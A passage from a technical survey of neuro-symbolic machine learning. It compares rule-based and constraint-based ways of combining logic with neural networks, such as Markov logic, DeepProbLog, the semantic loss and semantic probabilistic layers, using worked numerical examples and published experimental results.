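In their survey, Marra and colleagues use an example with two people, John and Mary. The formula smokes(Y) ← smokes(X) ∧ influences(X, Y) has weight 2, and smokes(X) ← stress(X) has weight 0.5. Suppose we know that John influences Mary, that there is no other influence, and that Mary isn't stressed. This leaves four possible worlds:

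| John smokes | Mary smokes | Probability if John isn't stressed | Probability if John is stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.319 | 0.426 |
| yes | no | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| no | yes | 0.319 | 0.258 |
| no | no | 0.319 | 0.258 |

If John isn't stressed, the only world that violates a formula is the one where he smokes and Mary doesn't. It violates one instance of a formula with weight 2, so it is e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely than each of the other three. If John is stressed, the two worlds where he doesn't smoke also violate a formula, but its weight is only 0.5, so each is e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 times less likely than the world where both people smoke.

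The formula about influence also lowers the probability that John smokes, from 0.5 without any formulas to 0.36 in the third column, because one of the two worlds where he smokes has become unlikely. If we find out that Mary doesn't smoke, it falls to 0.12. As a formula's weight grows towards infinity, the probability of the worlds that violate it approaches 0 and the formula becomes a hard constraint.

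### Adding networks to Markov logic

Markov logic on its own can't process images or text. *Relational Neural Machines* (Marra, Diligenti and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the exponent that contains a neural network's scores for the labels. Each formula still has a single number as its weight, which the system learns together with the network. The model reduces to an ordinary classifier if it has no formulas, and to Markov logic if it has no network.

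A world's probability is now proportional to the probability the network gives it, divided by e^w for each violated instance of a formula with weight w. Suppose paper A cites paper B, and each is about either AI or databases. The network gives A a 0.9 probability of being about AI, and B a 0.4 probability. Two formulas each have weight 1: AI papers cite AI papers, and database papers cite database papers.

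| Topics of A and B | Network alone | Violates a formula? | With the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, AI | 0.36 | no | 0.568 |
| AI, databases | 0.54 | yes | 0.314 |
| databases, AI | 0.04 | yes | 0.023 |
| databases, databases | 0.06 | no | 0.095 |

The most probable topic for B changes from databases to AI, although the network itself has not changed.

The weights depend on how often each formula holds in the training data. If the system treats every ground instance separately, which is an approximation, the best weight for a formula that is true in a share s of its instances is

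w = ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(n⁺ / n⁻),

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of truth assignments that satisfy and violate it. "If a, then b" is true in three of four assignments. If it holds in 95% of the data, its weight is 2.94 − 1.10 = 1.85. If it holds in only 75%, its weight is 0, because random truth values would satisfy it just as often. This lets the system ignore a useless formula. In one experiment, links between images of digits were supposed to connect consecutive digits, but some links were random. The system classified the test images perfectly when all links were right, and as well as the plain network when only about 10% were.

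For a large set of papers, there are too many worlds to list. Relational Neural Machines therefore let each label take any value between 0 and 1, replace the formulas with fuzzy versions, and improve the labels by gradient ascent while the network stays fixed. Marra and colleagues tested this on CiteSeer, a collection of 3,312 papers on six topics. With 10% of the papers used for training, the network alone classified 64.5% of the test papers correctly and the Relational Neural Machine 68.5%. Semantic-Based Regularization, which can also apply its fuzzy formulas at prediction time but can't learn their weights, reached 65.0%. In a second experiment, the test papers' citations were available during training. The network alone then reached 64.0%, the Relational Neural Machine 70.8% and Semantic-Based Regularization 70.3%, so learning the weights made little difference.

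NeuPSL (Pryor et al., 2023) makes the search for the best labels easier. It adds neural networks to Probabilistic Soft Logic, a relative of Markov logic in which atoms have degrees of truth. With Łukasiewicz connectives, each ground clause has a penalty that is zero if the clause holds and otherwise grows with the violation or its square. The weighted sum of these penalties is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

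For example, suppose John smokes to degree 0.9 and certainly influences Mary, but a network gives "Mary smokes" a degree of only 0.3. Let m be the final degree of "Mary smokes". If the influence formula has weight 2 and agreement with the network has weight 1, NeuPSL minimises 2(0.9 − m)² + (m − 0.3)² for m up to 0.9. The minimum is at m = 0.7, a compromise that still violates the formula by 0.2.

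### Learning the formulas too

These systems need someone to write the formulas. *Neural Markov Logic Networks* (Marra and Kuželka, 2019) replaces the formulas with a neural network that scores fragments of a world. A fragment consists of a few objects and all the facts about them. For Alice and Bob, with the predicates "smokes" and "is a friend of", there are six possible atoms, so the network's input is a list of six zeros and ones. The network scores this list once with Alice first and once with Bob first, and adds the two scores so that the order makes no difference. The average score over all fragments then replaces the formula counts in the exponent. Training raises the scores of observed worlds and lowers those of worlds to which the model currently assigns high probability. The model can learn that friends of smokers tend to smoke, but this knowledge is in the network's weights, where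 a person can't read it as a formula.

The model estimates probabilities with Gibbs sampling, which starts from one world and repeatedly redraws a single atom given all the others. This works poorly when a constraint is almost certain. Suppose the model has learned, with a weight of 10, that John and Mary either both smoke or both don't. To get from one of these worlds to the other, the sampler must pass through a world that is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times less likely, so it rarely switches. Marra and Kuželka avoided such strong constraints by randomly flipping some atoms in the training data, but the model then learns a slightly wrong distribution.

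*Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (Jung, Marra and Kuželka, 2026) instead runs several samplers at once, each with a different amount of noise, and regularly swaps their worlds. The noisy samplers move easily between likely worlds, and the swaps carry these worlds to the sampler with almost no noise. The new version also scores the whole world at once, because fragments of a fixed size can't express a property such as "no point in the graph is isolated". It matched specialised generators on small molecules. But it does not enforce the rules of chemistry, so an invalid molecule is improbable only if the network has learned to give it a low score.

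### Layers that rule out invalid outputs

A constraint layer gives every violating output a probability of exactly zero. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is the network's own distribution over outputs, and c is 1 if the output satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Z(x) is the total probability of valid outputs under q, which is the weighted model count.

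The earlier animal example had outputs of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse, and the three worlds that satisfy "exactly one" had probabilities 0.504, 0.054 and 0.024. The layer divides each probability by their sum and returns 0.866, 0.093 and 0.041. For this formula, the layer computes the same function as a softmax on the raw scores behind the three outputs. A softmax is therefore a constraint layer for "exactly one", and the semantic probabilistic layer can enforce any formula without variables whose circuit is small enough.

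If the image shows a cat, the training loss is −ln 0.866 = 0.14. This equals the ordinary loss on all three labels, −ln 0.504 = 0.69, minus the semantic loss of 0.54 (the figures are rounded). Training with the layer therefore doesn't teach the network to satisfy the formula without it. Outputs of 0.189, 0.024 and 0.011 would lead to almost the same final probabilities, although on their own they suggest that the image shows none of the three animals. An engineer who removes the layer after training can't expect valid outputs.

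The layer represents c as a circuit compiled from the formula. It can also represent q as a circuit, so the labels don't have to be independent under q. Suppose half the photos show both snow and skis and the other half show neither. Independent outputs of 0.5 would give "both" a probability of 0.25. An equal mixture of two distributions with independent labels, one with 0.9 for each label and one with 0.1, gives 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, which is closer to the true 0.5. If the two circuits split the variables in the same way, a program can multiply them and compute Z exactly.

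Other layers also guarantee valid outputs but accept fewer kinds of formula. MultiplexNet, by Hoernle and colleagues (2022), needs the constraint written as a list of alternatives joined by "or". It builds one version of the output for each alternative and learns which to choose. This works for "y is at most 3 or at least 7", but Ahmed and colleagues note that the list for their path-finding problem would have trillions of entries.

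Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz designed a layer for class hierarchies in 2020. If the network gives "cat" a score of 0.8 and "animal" 0.6, the layer raises "animal" to 0.8, the highest score among the class and its subclasses. Any threshold that accepts "cat" then also accepts "animal". A later version handles more formulas, but not all. On 12 classification tasks with hierarchies, the semantic probabilistic layer got significantly more outputs entirely right than the 2020 layer on 11 tasks and about as many on the other. On images of microalgae, for example, it got 58.7% entirely right, compared with 48.2% for the 2020 layer. The outputs of both layers always satisfied the hierarchy, so the layers differed only in how often they selected the correct output from the valid ones.

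### What a hard guarantee covers

With a semantic probabilistic layer, the most probable output satisfies the formula for every input, even one that is nothing like the training data. The guarantee applies to the output as a whole, so deciding each label separately can violate the formula. For example, if the layer returns 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three animals and a program accepts only labels with a probability above 0.5, the program accepts none of them and violates "exactly one".

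An output that obeys the formula can still be wrong. If the image shows a horse, the answer "cat" still satisfies "exactly one". *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". The layer rules out only one of the eight combinations of these three labels: a green light, a clear road and a stationary car. If the network mistakes a red light for a green one, "green, clear, forward" is a valid output and the car drives through the red light.

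The formula can also be wrong. If its author forgets the condition about the road, the layer gives zero probability to stopping at a green light when a pedestrian is crossing. Training data can't correct this, because the layer always rules that output out. By contrast, an incorrect formula in the semantic loss only biases training, as Bortolotti and colleagues note. If the layer's formula contradicts itself, no output is valid and Z is 0, so the layer can't return a prediction.

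### Combining logic with numerical limits

Engineering rules often mix logic with quantities. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) introduces a layer for rules such as "if it is hot, run the chiller at 0.45 or more, or the fan at 0.75 or more". For each input, the layer collects the rules that apply and moves the network's prediction to the nearest point that satisfies all of them.

Suppose the network predicts y = 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. One rule requires y ≤ 3 or y ≥ 6, and another requires y ≤ 4 or y ≥ 7. The valid values are therefore 0 to 3 and 7 to 10, and the nearest to 4.5 is 3. The gap between the two ranges is a problem because fast optimisation methods need a convex set, which has no gaps. Filling the gap would make the set convex, but it would also make 4.5 valid.

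Pal and Li solve this by adding the distance from the prediction as a second coordinate before filling the gap. The nearest valid values become (3, 1.5) and (7, 2.5), and the filled region lies on or above the straight line between them. At y = 4.5 the line's height is 1.875, so the lowest point is (3, 1.5), and the layer returns 3.

The result is valid only if the solver returns a corner of the region. If the network had predicted 5, both 3 and 7 would be at distance 2, the line between them would be flat, and a solver could stop at the invalid value 5. Standard methods such as the simplex algorithm return corners. The layer also has to combine the rules before it fills the gaps, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rules. A version that fills the gaps for each rule separately needs less computation, but it does not guarantee that every corner is valid.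 For the prediction of 4.5, it has a corner at y = 5.5, which violates both rules but is at the same minimum height of 1.5.

On simulated data for a cooling system, the exact version obeyed every rule, including in hotter and more humid conditions than in training, and it was more accurate than a network trained with a penalty. Pal and Li also used it to identify blood cells from gene activity. Here a typical rule states that if certain marker genes are active, at least one of a few cell types must get a high enough probability. The table shows the average F1 score (1 is perfect) and the share of cells for which each method obeyed the rules:

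| Method | F1, 12 training cells | Rules obeyed | F1, 469 training cells | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.23 | 11% | 0.71 | 74% |
| Network with exact layer | 0.33 | 91% | 0.67 | 88% |
| Random choice among what the rules allow | 0.16 | 98% | 0.17 | 98% |

The random choice obeyed the rules most often and was by far the worst at identifying cells when more training data was available. The F1 scores of the other two methods differ by about as much as scores vary between the three runs. The layer's compliance is also lower than it should be. The layer leaves the network's output unchanged for cells where the rules contradict each other, but Pal and Li excluded those cells from the measurement. A caption in the paper gives 100% compliance for the remaining cells, whereas the detailed results range from 88% to 95%.

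### Generating valid data

In *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, Upreti and Belle (2026) study networks that generate artificial data, such as the properties of molecules. One network, the generator, produces samples, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Earlier work used Logic Tensor Networks to add formulas to the generator's loss. One formula states that a molecule's internal energy at room temperature, U, is higher than its energy at absolute zero, U₀.

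This formula is hard to train with because, in the real data, the difference U − U₀ varies about 90,000 times less than the energies themselves. The formula's truth degree is an S-shaped function of this difference, with a steep part about as wide as the real differences (call this width s). At a difference of 10s, the gradient is about 5,500 times smaller than its maximum. A generator that has learned the right range of energies, but not how closely U follows U₀, mostly produces differences thousands of times larger than s, so only about one sample in 100,000 has a useful gradient. In the experiments, generated molecules satisfied such orderings 49% of the time without a penalty and 58% with one.

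Exact equations are even harder to satisfy. One formula requires an orbital energy to equal the sum of two other properties. Whatever the penalty, a generator that draws its outputs from a continuous range satisfies such an equation exactly with probability 0. Upreti and Belle conclude that the obstacle is "a property of soft satisfaction itself" and would affect other penalties too. They did not test other penalties, and for inequalities the argument applies only when the real differences are tiny compared with the data. In taxi records, for instance, the total charge must exceed the basic fare, and an ordinary generator already gets this right for most samples.

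A hard layer does not guarantee realistic data either. In 2024, Stoian, Giunchiglia and colleagues introduced a layer that moves every value outside its permitted range to the nearest limit. All its outputs are valid, but in these experiments nearly all generated molecules had almost no difference between U and U₀, and taxi trips took almost no time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the generated and real energy differences was 1.00, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones.

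Upreti and Belle instead let the network generate U₀ and another number z, and compute U = U₀ + ln(1 + e^z). The logarithm is always positive, so every sample is valid. The discriminator receives z directly, on the same scale as the other properties, so it can compare the generated differences with real ones. This reduced the distance to 0.04. The method covers only linear inequalities and equations. It also does worse than moving values to the limit when the differences are whole numbers or often exactly zero, so a combined version chooses between the two methods for each variable. Where the program computes a value this way, the constraint becomes a directed rule, because the network generates U₀ and z and the program then computes U from them.

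## Do rules and constraints differ in meaning, or only in how they are computed?

For many problems in this field, rules and constraints express the same knowledge and differ only in the order of computation. In the energy example, a constraint became a rule without any change in what it required of the data. Rules and constraints differ in meaning when definitions refer to themselves, because only what can be derived from the rules then counts as true, whereas constraints allow anything consistent with them.

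### The same number under two names

The semantic loss of Xu and colleagues is the negative logarithm of a formula's weighted model count, with independent atoms. In DeepProbLog, as Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) define it, the probability of a query is also a weighted model count over independent facts. Take a formula φ whose atoms are all neural facts, and add the rule satisfied ← φ to a program. If the constant factor in the semantic loss is 1, then

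semantic loss of φ = −ln P(satisfied).

The undirected alarm example can serve as a check. Its three networks gave the alarm a probability of 0.2, burglary 0.6 and earthquake 0.3. In a DeepProbLog program, all three atoms become neural facts, and the formula becomes three rules:

- satisfied ← alarm ∧ burglary
- satisfied ← alarm ∧ earthquake
- satisfied ← ¬alarm ∧ ¬burglary ∧ ¬earthquake

At least one of the first two rules applies with probability 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144, and the last applies with probability 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224. The total is 0.368, as before, so training the program on the label "satisfied is true" gives a loss of 1.00 and the same gradients as the penalty.

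The directed version gave 0.72 because it had no network for the alarm and computed the answer to a different query. This result is also a weighted model count.

The equality holds only if both systems treat the outputs the same way. For the image with outputs of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse, the semantic loss of "exactly one class" was 0.54 because semantic loss treats the three outputs as independent. A DeepProbLog neural predicate with the same softmax outputs makes exactly one class true in every world, so the formula has probability 1 and the loss is 0.

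### A definition that covers both

De Smet and De Raedt generalise this observation. Their definition of neuro-symbolic inference has two ingredients. The logic function l(φ, ω) gives the value of the formula φ in the world ω, and the belief function b(φ, ω) gives the weight of that world, usually with the help of a neural network. Inference computes

F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. If atoms have truth degrees, there are infinitely many worlds and an integral replaces the sum.

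For the formula happy ⇒ (coffee ∨ publication), suppose a network outputs independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The logic function is 0 only in the world with happiness but neither coffee nor a publication, which has weight 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288. The result is therefore 0.712. Other systems use different ingredients:

| System | Logic function | Belief function |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, semantic loss | 1 if the formula is true, otherwise 0 | Product of independent probabilities |
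| Semantic probabilistic layer | 1 if the formula is true, otherwise 0 | Distribution represented by a circuit |
| Logic Tensor Networks, Semantic-Based Regularization | Truth degree of the formula | All weight on the one world that the network outputs |
| NeuPSL | Truth degree of the formula | Distribution over all fuzzy worlds |

The last two rows can give different answers even when the average truth degrees are the same. Suppose happy has degree 1 in two fuzzy worlds, while coffee and publication both have degree 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the formula has degree 0.4 in the first world and 1 in the second, so its expected degree is 0.7 if the worlds have equal weight. A system that put all the weight on the average world, where coffee and publication both have degree 0.5, would return 1.

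De Smet and De Raedt's definition would need another operation to find the single most probable world, because that requires a maximum instead of a sum. More importantly, the definition covers inference but not learning, so it does not distinguish a formula in the loss from the same formula in the architecture. It also allows any logic function, including one that counts only what a program can derive. Rules and constraints can therefore use the same outer sum and still differ in which worlds make a formula true.

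DeepLog, a system by Derkinderen and colleagues, implements the definition in software. A programmer writes ground formulas and chooses a set of values and operations for each part, such as true and false with "and" and "or", or probabilities with addition and multiplication. The system compiles the result into circuits. Replacing the Boolean operations with those of a t-norm changes the logic from true-or-false to fuzzy without changing the rest of the model.

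Moving the logic between the architecture and the loss takes only a few lines of code. In digit addition, when the logic is in the architecture, the network outputs digit probabilities and the circuit computes the sum from them. When the logic is in the loss, the network predicts both the digits and the sum, and the circuit helps train these predictions to agree. At prediction time, the system uses the network's own answer for the sum. The two versions use the same program and circuit, but their accuracy differs greatly on longer numbers.

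Derkinderen and colleagues compare DeepLog with two other attempts at unification, both from 2024. Neuro-symbolic energy-based models, by Dickens and colleagues, describe each system by an energy function, a score that is low for compatible inputs and outputs. Different systems can then share methods for inference and training, but the score doesn't show how each system uses its logic. ULLER, by van Krieken and colleagues, is a common language based on first-order logic. A user writes the knowledge once, but its meaning still depends on whether a system interprets it with Boolean, fuzzy or probabilistic logic.

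### One least model or many models

A set of definite clauses always has a least model, which contains exactly the atoms that follow from the clauses. For instance, Marra and colleagues take the facts a and b with the rules d ← a ∧ b and b ← c. The least model makes a, b and d true and c false, because nothing implies c. A general clause need not have a least model. The clause a ∨ b has the models {a}, {b} and {a, b}, but none is least because neither {a} nor {b} contains the other.

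Even for definite clauses, a constraint system considers every model and a logic program only the least one. Take John and Mary again, but let them influence each other, and suppose neither is stressed. The remaining clauses are

smokes(mary) ← smokes(john)
smokes(john) ← smokes(mary).

Forward chaining has no smoker to start from, so it derives nothing. Backward chaining tries to prove that Mary smokes by proving that John does, which requires a proof that Mary smokes, so it never reaches a fact. Under the closed-world assumption, neither of them smokes. The two readings treat the four possible worlds as follows:

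| Mary smokes | John smokes | Satisfies the constraints? | Derived by the program? | Markov logic, both weights 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | yes | 0.44 |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 0.44 |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.06 |
| no | yes | no | no | 0.06 |

Mary smokes with probability 0 in ProbLog and 0.5 in Markov logic. The results still differ if the constraints are made hard, because the first two worlds then have probability 0.5 each. Marra and colleagues trace the difference to how the two languages distribute probability. ProbLog gives all the probability of a choice of facts to one least model, whereas Markov logic has to divide probability among several models. It does so equally, following the principle of maximum entropy, which assumes nothing beyond what the formulas state.

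The difference also matters in training. Suppose two networks predict from photographs that Mary and John each smoke with probability 0.9. The constraints hold if both people smoke or neither does, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the gradient of the semantic loss pushes both predictions up towards 1. If both predictions were 0.4, it would push them down towards 0. Training with these constraints pushes the networks to agree, but the answer they move towards depends on their initial predictions.

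The program's reading is correct if stress and influence are the only reasons people smoke, because someone must then have started because of stress. If people also start for other reasons, the constraint reading is correct, since it leaves both possibilities open. A ProbLog programmer can allow for other reasons by adding a probabilistic fact for each person, but has to choose or learn its probability.

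### Why "if and only if" is not always enough

For the alarm, replacing "if" with "if and only if" made the constraint match the program. The same change fails for the smokers. The formula smokes(mary) ↔ (smokes(john) ∨ stress(mary)) and its counterpart for John still allow both to smoke when neither is stressed, because each person's smoking makes the right-hand side of the other's formula true.

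Another constraint can exclude this case by requiring that, if Mary or John smokes, at least one of them is stressed. In a larger group, every set of people who influence one another in a circle needs a similar constraint. Ten people who all influence each other need 1,013 of them, one for each set of two or more people. Extra atoms that record the order of derivation can shorten the encoding, but someone still has to add them. De Raedt and colleagues note that systems that ground a program for a constraint solver may first have to break its cycles.

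Reachability has the same problem. Two rules define which towns one can reach by road:

reach(X, Y) ← road(X, Y)
reach(X, Y) ← road(X, Z) ∧ reach(Z, Y).

Suppose roads run both ways between towns A and B, but no road leads to C. The program finds no proof that A reaches C. The same rules read as constraints, even with "if and only if", allow a world in which A reaches C because B does, and B reaches C because A does. By a standard result of logic, no set of first-order formulas using only the predicate "road" defines reachability in every graph. This affects any definition that follows a chain of unknown length, such as which computers a virus can infect or which companies a person controls through other companies.

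If there are no cycles, a recursive definition means the same thing as a program and as an "if and only if" statement. The definition of "ancestor" is an example, because nobody is their own ancestor in a real family tree. Constraints can also describe paths on a fixed map, because the number of possible paths is finite. Xu and colleagues used them this way for a 4-by-4 grid.

On a fixed map, one can also translate a recursive query into a formula about roads alone. Let the roads from A to C, A to B and B to C exist independently with probabilities 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. Then

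reach(A, C) ↔ road(A, C) ∨ (road(A, B) ∧ road(B, C)),

which has probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. A possible road from B back to A would not change this formula, since going in a circle adds no new way to get to C. The semantic loss of the right-hand side is −ln 0.58 = 0.54, exactly the loss for the DeepProbLog query. So the two approaches agree again once someone, or a compiler, has worked out which combinations of facts support the query. The translation applies only to that map and query, and it can become very long if there are many paths.

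### What constraints express more easily

Definite clauses can't prevent atoms from being true together, because a world in which every atom is true satisfies all of them. A constraint can state such an exclusion directly, as in "no image shows both a cat and a dog", which in clause form has two conditions and no conclusion. DeepProbLog can build some exclusions into a neural predicate, which chooses one class from a list, but an exclusion between the outputs of separate networks requires an extra query or evidence.

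Disjunctions are similar. A doctor may know that a patient has flu or a cold without knowing which. The constraint flu ∨ cold expresses exactly that. A ProbLog programmer instead has to introduce a choice between the two illnesses, give it probabilities, and decide whether the patient can have both.

A constraint also implies its contrapositive without any extra formula. If every raven is black, then a white bird is not a raven. Applying the rule black ← raven forward can't derive this, because the rule only produces conclusions about blackness. ProbLog can still reach the right answer by treating "not black" as evidence, just as it computes the probability of a burglary from John's call.

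### Four choices that often go together

Much of the confusion about rules and constraints comes from treating four design choices as one:

- whether a formula defines its conclusion or restricts the possible worlds
- whether the logic is in the architecture or the loss
- whether it is hard or soft
- whether the system still uses it at prediction time

Six of the systems described so far combine these choices in different ways:

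| System | Reading | Location | Strictness | Used at prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Definition | Architecture | Hard | Yes |
| KBANN | Definition | Architecture | Soft, since training can revise the rules | Yes |
| Semantic loss | Restriction | Loss | Soft | No |
| Semantic-Based Regularization | Restriction | Loss | Soft | Optional |
| Relational Neural Machines | Restriction | Architecture | Soft, with learned weights | Yes |
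| Semantic probabilistic layer | Restriction | Architecture | Hard | Yes |

DeepProbLog and the semantic loss differ in all four columns, which is probably why they are so often the typical examples of the two approaches. The other rows show that the choices can be made separately. No system in the table puts a definition in the loss, but DeepLog does in its second version of digit addition.

Whether a designer can change the knowledge without retraining depends on whether the system uses the logic at prediction time, not on how it reads the formulas. Marra and colleagues credit proof-based systems with allowing this, but editing the formula in a semantic probabilistic layer also changes the next prediction. An edit to a definition in DeepLog's loss, however, has no effect until the network is retrained.

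Published classifications also mix the choices. In their 2020 survey, De Raedt and colleagues treated grounding versus proofs as a separate dimension. They classified Neural LP and Lifted Relational Neural Networks as grounding-based in the text, but listed the latter as proof-based in their table. In the 2024 version, Marra and colleagues merged this dimension with directed versus undirected and classified both systems as proof-based.

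The same system can be classified differently depending on the criterion. Neural LP can be classified as grounding-based by when variables get their values, because it prepares matrices for all objects in advance. It can also be classified as proof-based by what the rules do, since it uses them as steps towards a conclusion. Both surveys treat the two systems as directed.

### Systems that mix rules and constraints

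NeurASP, which Yang, Ishay and Lee introduced in 2020, takes neural predicates from DeepProbLog and adds them to answer set programming. This kind of logic programming allows several models but still requires every true atom to have a derivation. It selects worlds called stable models by a test:

1. Guess which atoms are true.
2. Delete each rule with a negated condition that the guess makes false, and drop the negated conditions from the remaining rules.
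3. Compute the least model of what is left. The guess is stable if it equals this model.

Marra and colleagues represent a ∨ b by the rules a ← ¬b and b ← ¬a. If the guess is "only a", the test deletes the second rule and turns the first into the fact a, so the guess is stable. "Only b" is stable for the same reason. If the guess is "both", the test deletes both rules, and the least model is empty, so the guess is not stable.

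The rules for the two smokers contain no negations to remove, and their least model has no smokers, so the guess that both smoke fails. Answer set programming thus treats recursion as a program does, but it can also express alternatives. Its rules without a conclusion exclude stable models, as constraints would. For example, a NeurASP programmer can define reachability recursively and then forbid any route through a flooded town.

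SLASH (2022) uses the same kind of logic but can also represent beliefs with probabilistic circuits, as De Smet and De Raedt note. Marra and colleagues classify both systems as proof-based and model-based.

Concordia mixes the approaches differently, by running a network and a set of weighted formulas side by side on the same task. The formulas belong to a logical model, such as Markov logic or Probabilistic Soft Logic, that makes its own prediction for each input. *Parallel Neurosymbolic Integration with Concordia* (Feldstein, Jurčius and Tsamoura, 2023) contrasts this with "stratified" systems such as DeepProbLog, where a network handles perception and the logic handles the rest of the task.

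The logic affects the network in two places. During training, the loss includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's distribution is from the logic's. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the logic gives them 0.4 and 0.6, this term is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18.

At prediction time, a second network, called a gate, sets the weight of each part for the given input. If the first network has a weight of 0.75, the final probability of the first class is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.625. The formulas are therefore soft constraints that act both in the loss and at prediction. Feldstein and colleagues leave the gate out in unsupervised training because there are no labels to train it.

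Feldstein and colleagues tested Concordia on recognising what a group of people in a video is doing. Adding the formulas raised the average accuracy of two image networks, Inception-v3 from 89.7% to 92.8% and MobileNet from 90.1% to 90.7%. With half the training data, the gain grew from 3.0 to 4.1 percentage points for Inception-v3 and from 0.7 to 1.3 for MobileNet. They also found that training could reduce the weights of unhelpful formulas to zero, so a user can include formulas without being sure they help.

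Logical Neural Networks, which Riegel and colleagues introduced in 2020, compile formulas into an architecture but pass information through it in both directions. Each neuron represents an atom or part of a formula and stores lower and upper bounds on its truth degree. Bounds of 0 and 1 mean nothing is known about that degree.

Suppose "if it is a raven, it is black" is completely true under Łukasiewicz logic, so "black" must be at least as true as "raven". If "raven" has a lower bound of 0.8, the network raises the lower bound of "black" to 0.8. If "black" has an upper bound of 0.3, the network lowers the upper bound of "raven" to 0.3, by the contrapositive. If both bounds are given, the lower bound of "black" (0.8) exceeds its upper bound (0.3), and training can penalise this contradiction. For Mary and John, the bounds on smoking stay at 0 and 1 because the formulas imply neither that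 they smoke nor that they don't.

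## Which approach predicts better, with correct rules and with wrong ones?

The neuro-symbolic systems in published comparisons usually differ in several ways at once, such as the network, the type of logic and the quality of the software. DeepLog can run the same formula in the architecture or in the loss with everything else unchanged, and Derkinderen and colleagues used it to compare the two. They trained the same small image network ten times in each condition and reported the median result.

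One task is visual Sudoku. The system receives images of handwritten digits in a 4×4 grid and must decide whether the grid is valid, meaning that no row, column or box contains the same digit twice. The other task is digit addition, with numbers of one to four digits. In both tasks, only the final answer has a label. The directed version computes the answer from the digits. The penalty version has separate outputs for the digits and the answer, and uses the answer output as its prediction.

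The table gives average precision for Sudoku, which is about 50% for random guesses if half the grids are valid, and the percentage of correct sums for addition:

| Logic | Place | Sudoku | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Architecture | 99.71 | 97.90 | 95.64 | 94.21 | 91.76 |
| Product | Architecture | 99.69 | 97.87 | 96.08 | 94.06 | 91.72 |
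| Gödel | Architecture | 99.23 | 64.18 | 36.54 | 4.74 | 0.32 |
| Łukasiewicz | Architecture | 50.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Probabilistic | Loss | 52.70 | 97.26 | 83.66 | 1.86 | 0.04 |
| Product | Loss | 52.28 | 97.38 | 88.42 | 1.29 | 0.24 |
| Gödel | Loss | 58.30 | 97.52 | 87.16 | 3.03 | 0.00 |
| Łukasiewicz | Loss | 51.74 | 37.27 | 83.06 | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| None (plain network) | – | 52.71 | 97.46 | 79.36 | 1.02 | 0.00 |

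With probabilistic logic, the directed version was almost perfect on Sudoku, while the penalty version did no better than the plain network. On addition, the two versions did about equally well with one-digit numbers, but the penalty version failed almost completely with numbers of three or more digits.

Gödel logic reversed the ranking for one-digit numbers, with 64.18% accuracy when the logic was in the architecture and 97.52% when it was in the loss. In the architecture, the whole learning signal passes through the logic, so the missing gradients of Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic do the most harm there. Łukasiewicz logic reached 0.90% in the architecture, roughly what a system would get by always answering 0. In the loss, the answer part also learns directly from the labels, so a poor operator usually does less damage. But the plain network reached 97.46% without any logic, so the formula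 probably contributed little to the Gödel penalty's result. The Łukasiewicz penalty made one-digit addition much worse, and the middle half of its runs ranged from 15% to 93%.

### Why the penalty fell behind

Derkinderen and colleagues attribute the gap to what each network has to learn. In the directed version, the network only has to recognise digits, which is no harder in a long number than in a short one. In the penalty version, it also has to learn addition or the rules of Sudoku, because the system doesn't use the formula when it makes a prediction.

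Their figures allow a rough check of this explanation. If the rules do all the arithmetic, long sums are harder only because they contain more digits to misread. An accuracy of 97.9% on one-digit numbers corresponds to reading each digit correctly with probability √0.979 ≈ 0.989, so the accuracy for numbers with N digits should be about 0.979 to the power N. A network that learns sums from examples depends instead on how many examples it gets of each sum. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which limits the number of examples if each image appears only once:

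| Digits per number | Directed version, predicted | Directed version, measured | Training examples per possible sum | Penalty version, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 97.9% | 1,579 | 97.3% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 95.6% | 75 | 83.7% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 5 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 91.8% | 0.4 | 0.04% |

The directed version stays within half a percentage point of the prediction. The penalty version's accuracy collapses between two and three digits, where the number of examples per sum drops from 75 to 5. The shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain the collapse. In a version of the task that treats each digit of the sum as a separate question with only ten possible answers, the plain network still got no four-digit sums right, while the directed version reached 85.0% on ten-digit numbers.

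The network may still have learned to read digits from the penalty. If the answer part has fitted the training labels and gives the correct sum a probability of 1, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predicted digits add up to that sum, which is the same loss as in the directed version. The digit part can therefore learn as it does in DeepProbLog, but the system takes its answer from the answer part, which may only have memorised the training examples. Applying the addition rule to the predicted digits instead would make the system directed.

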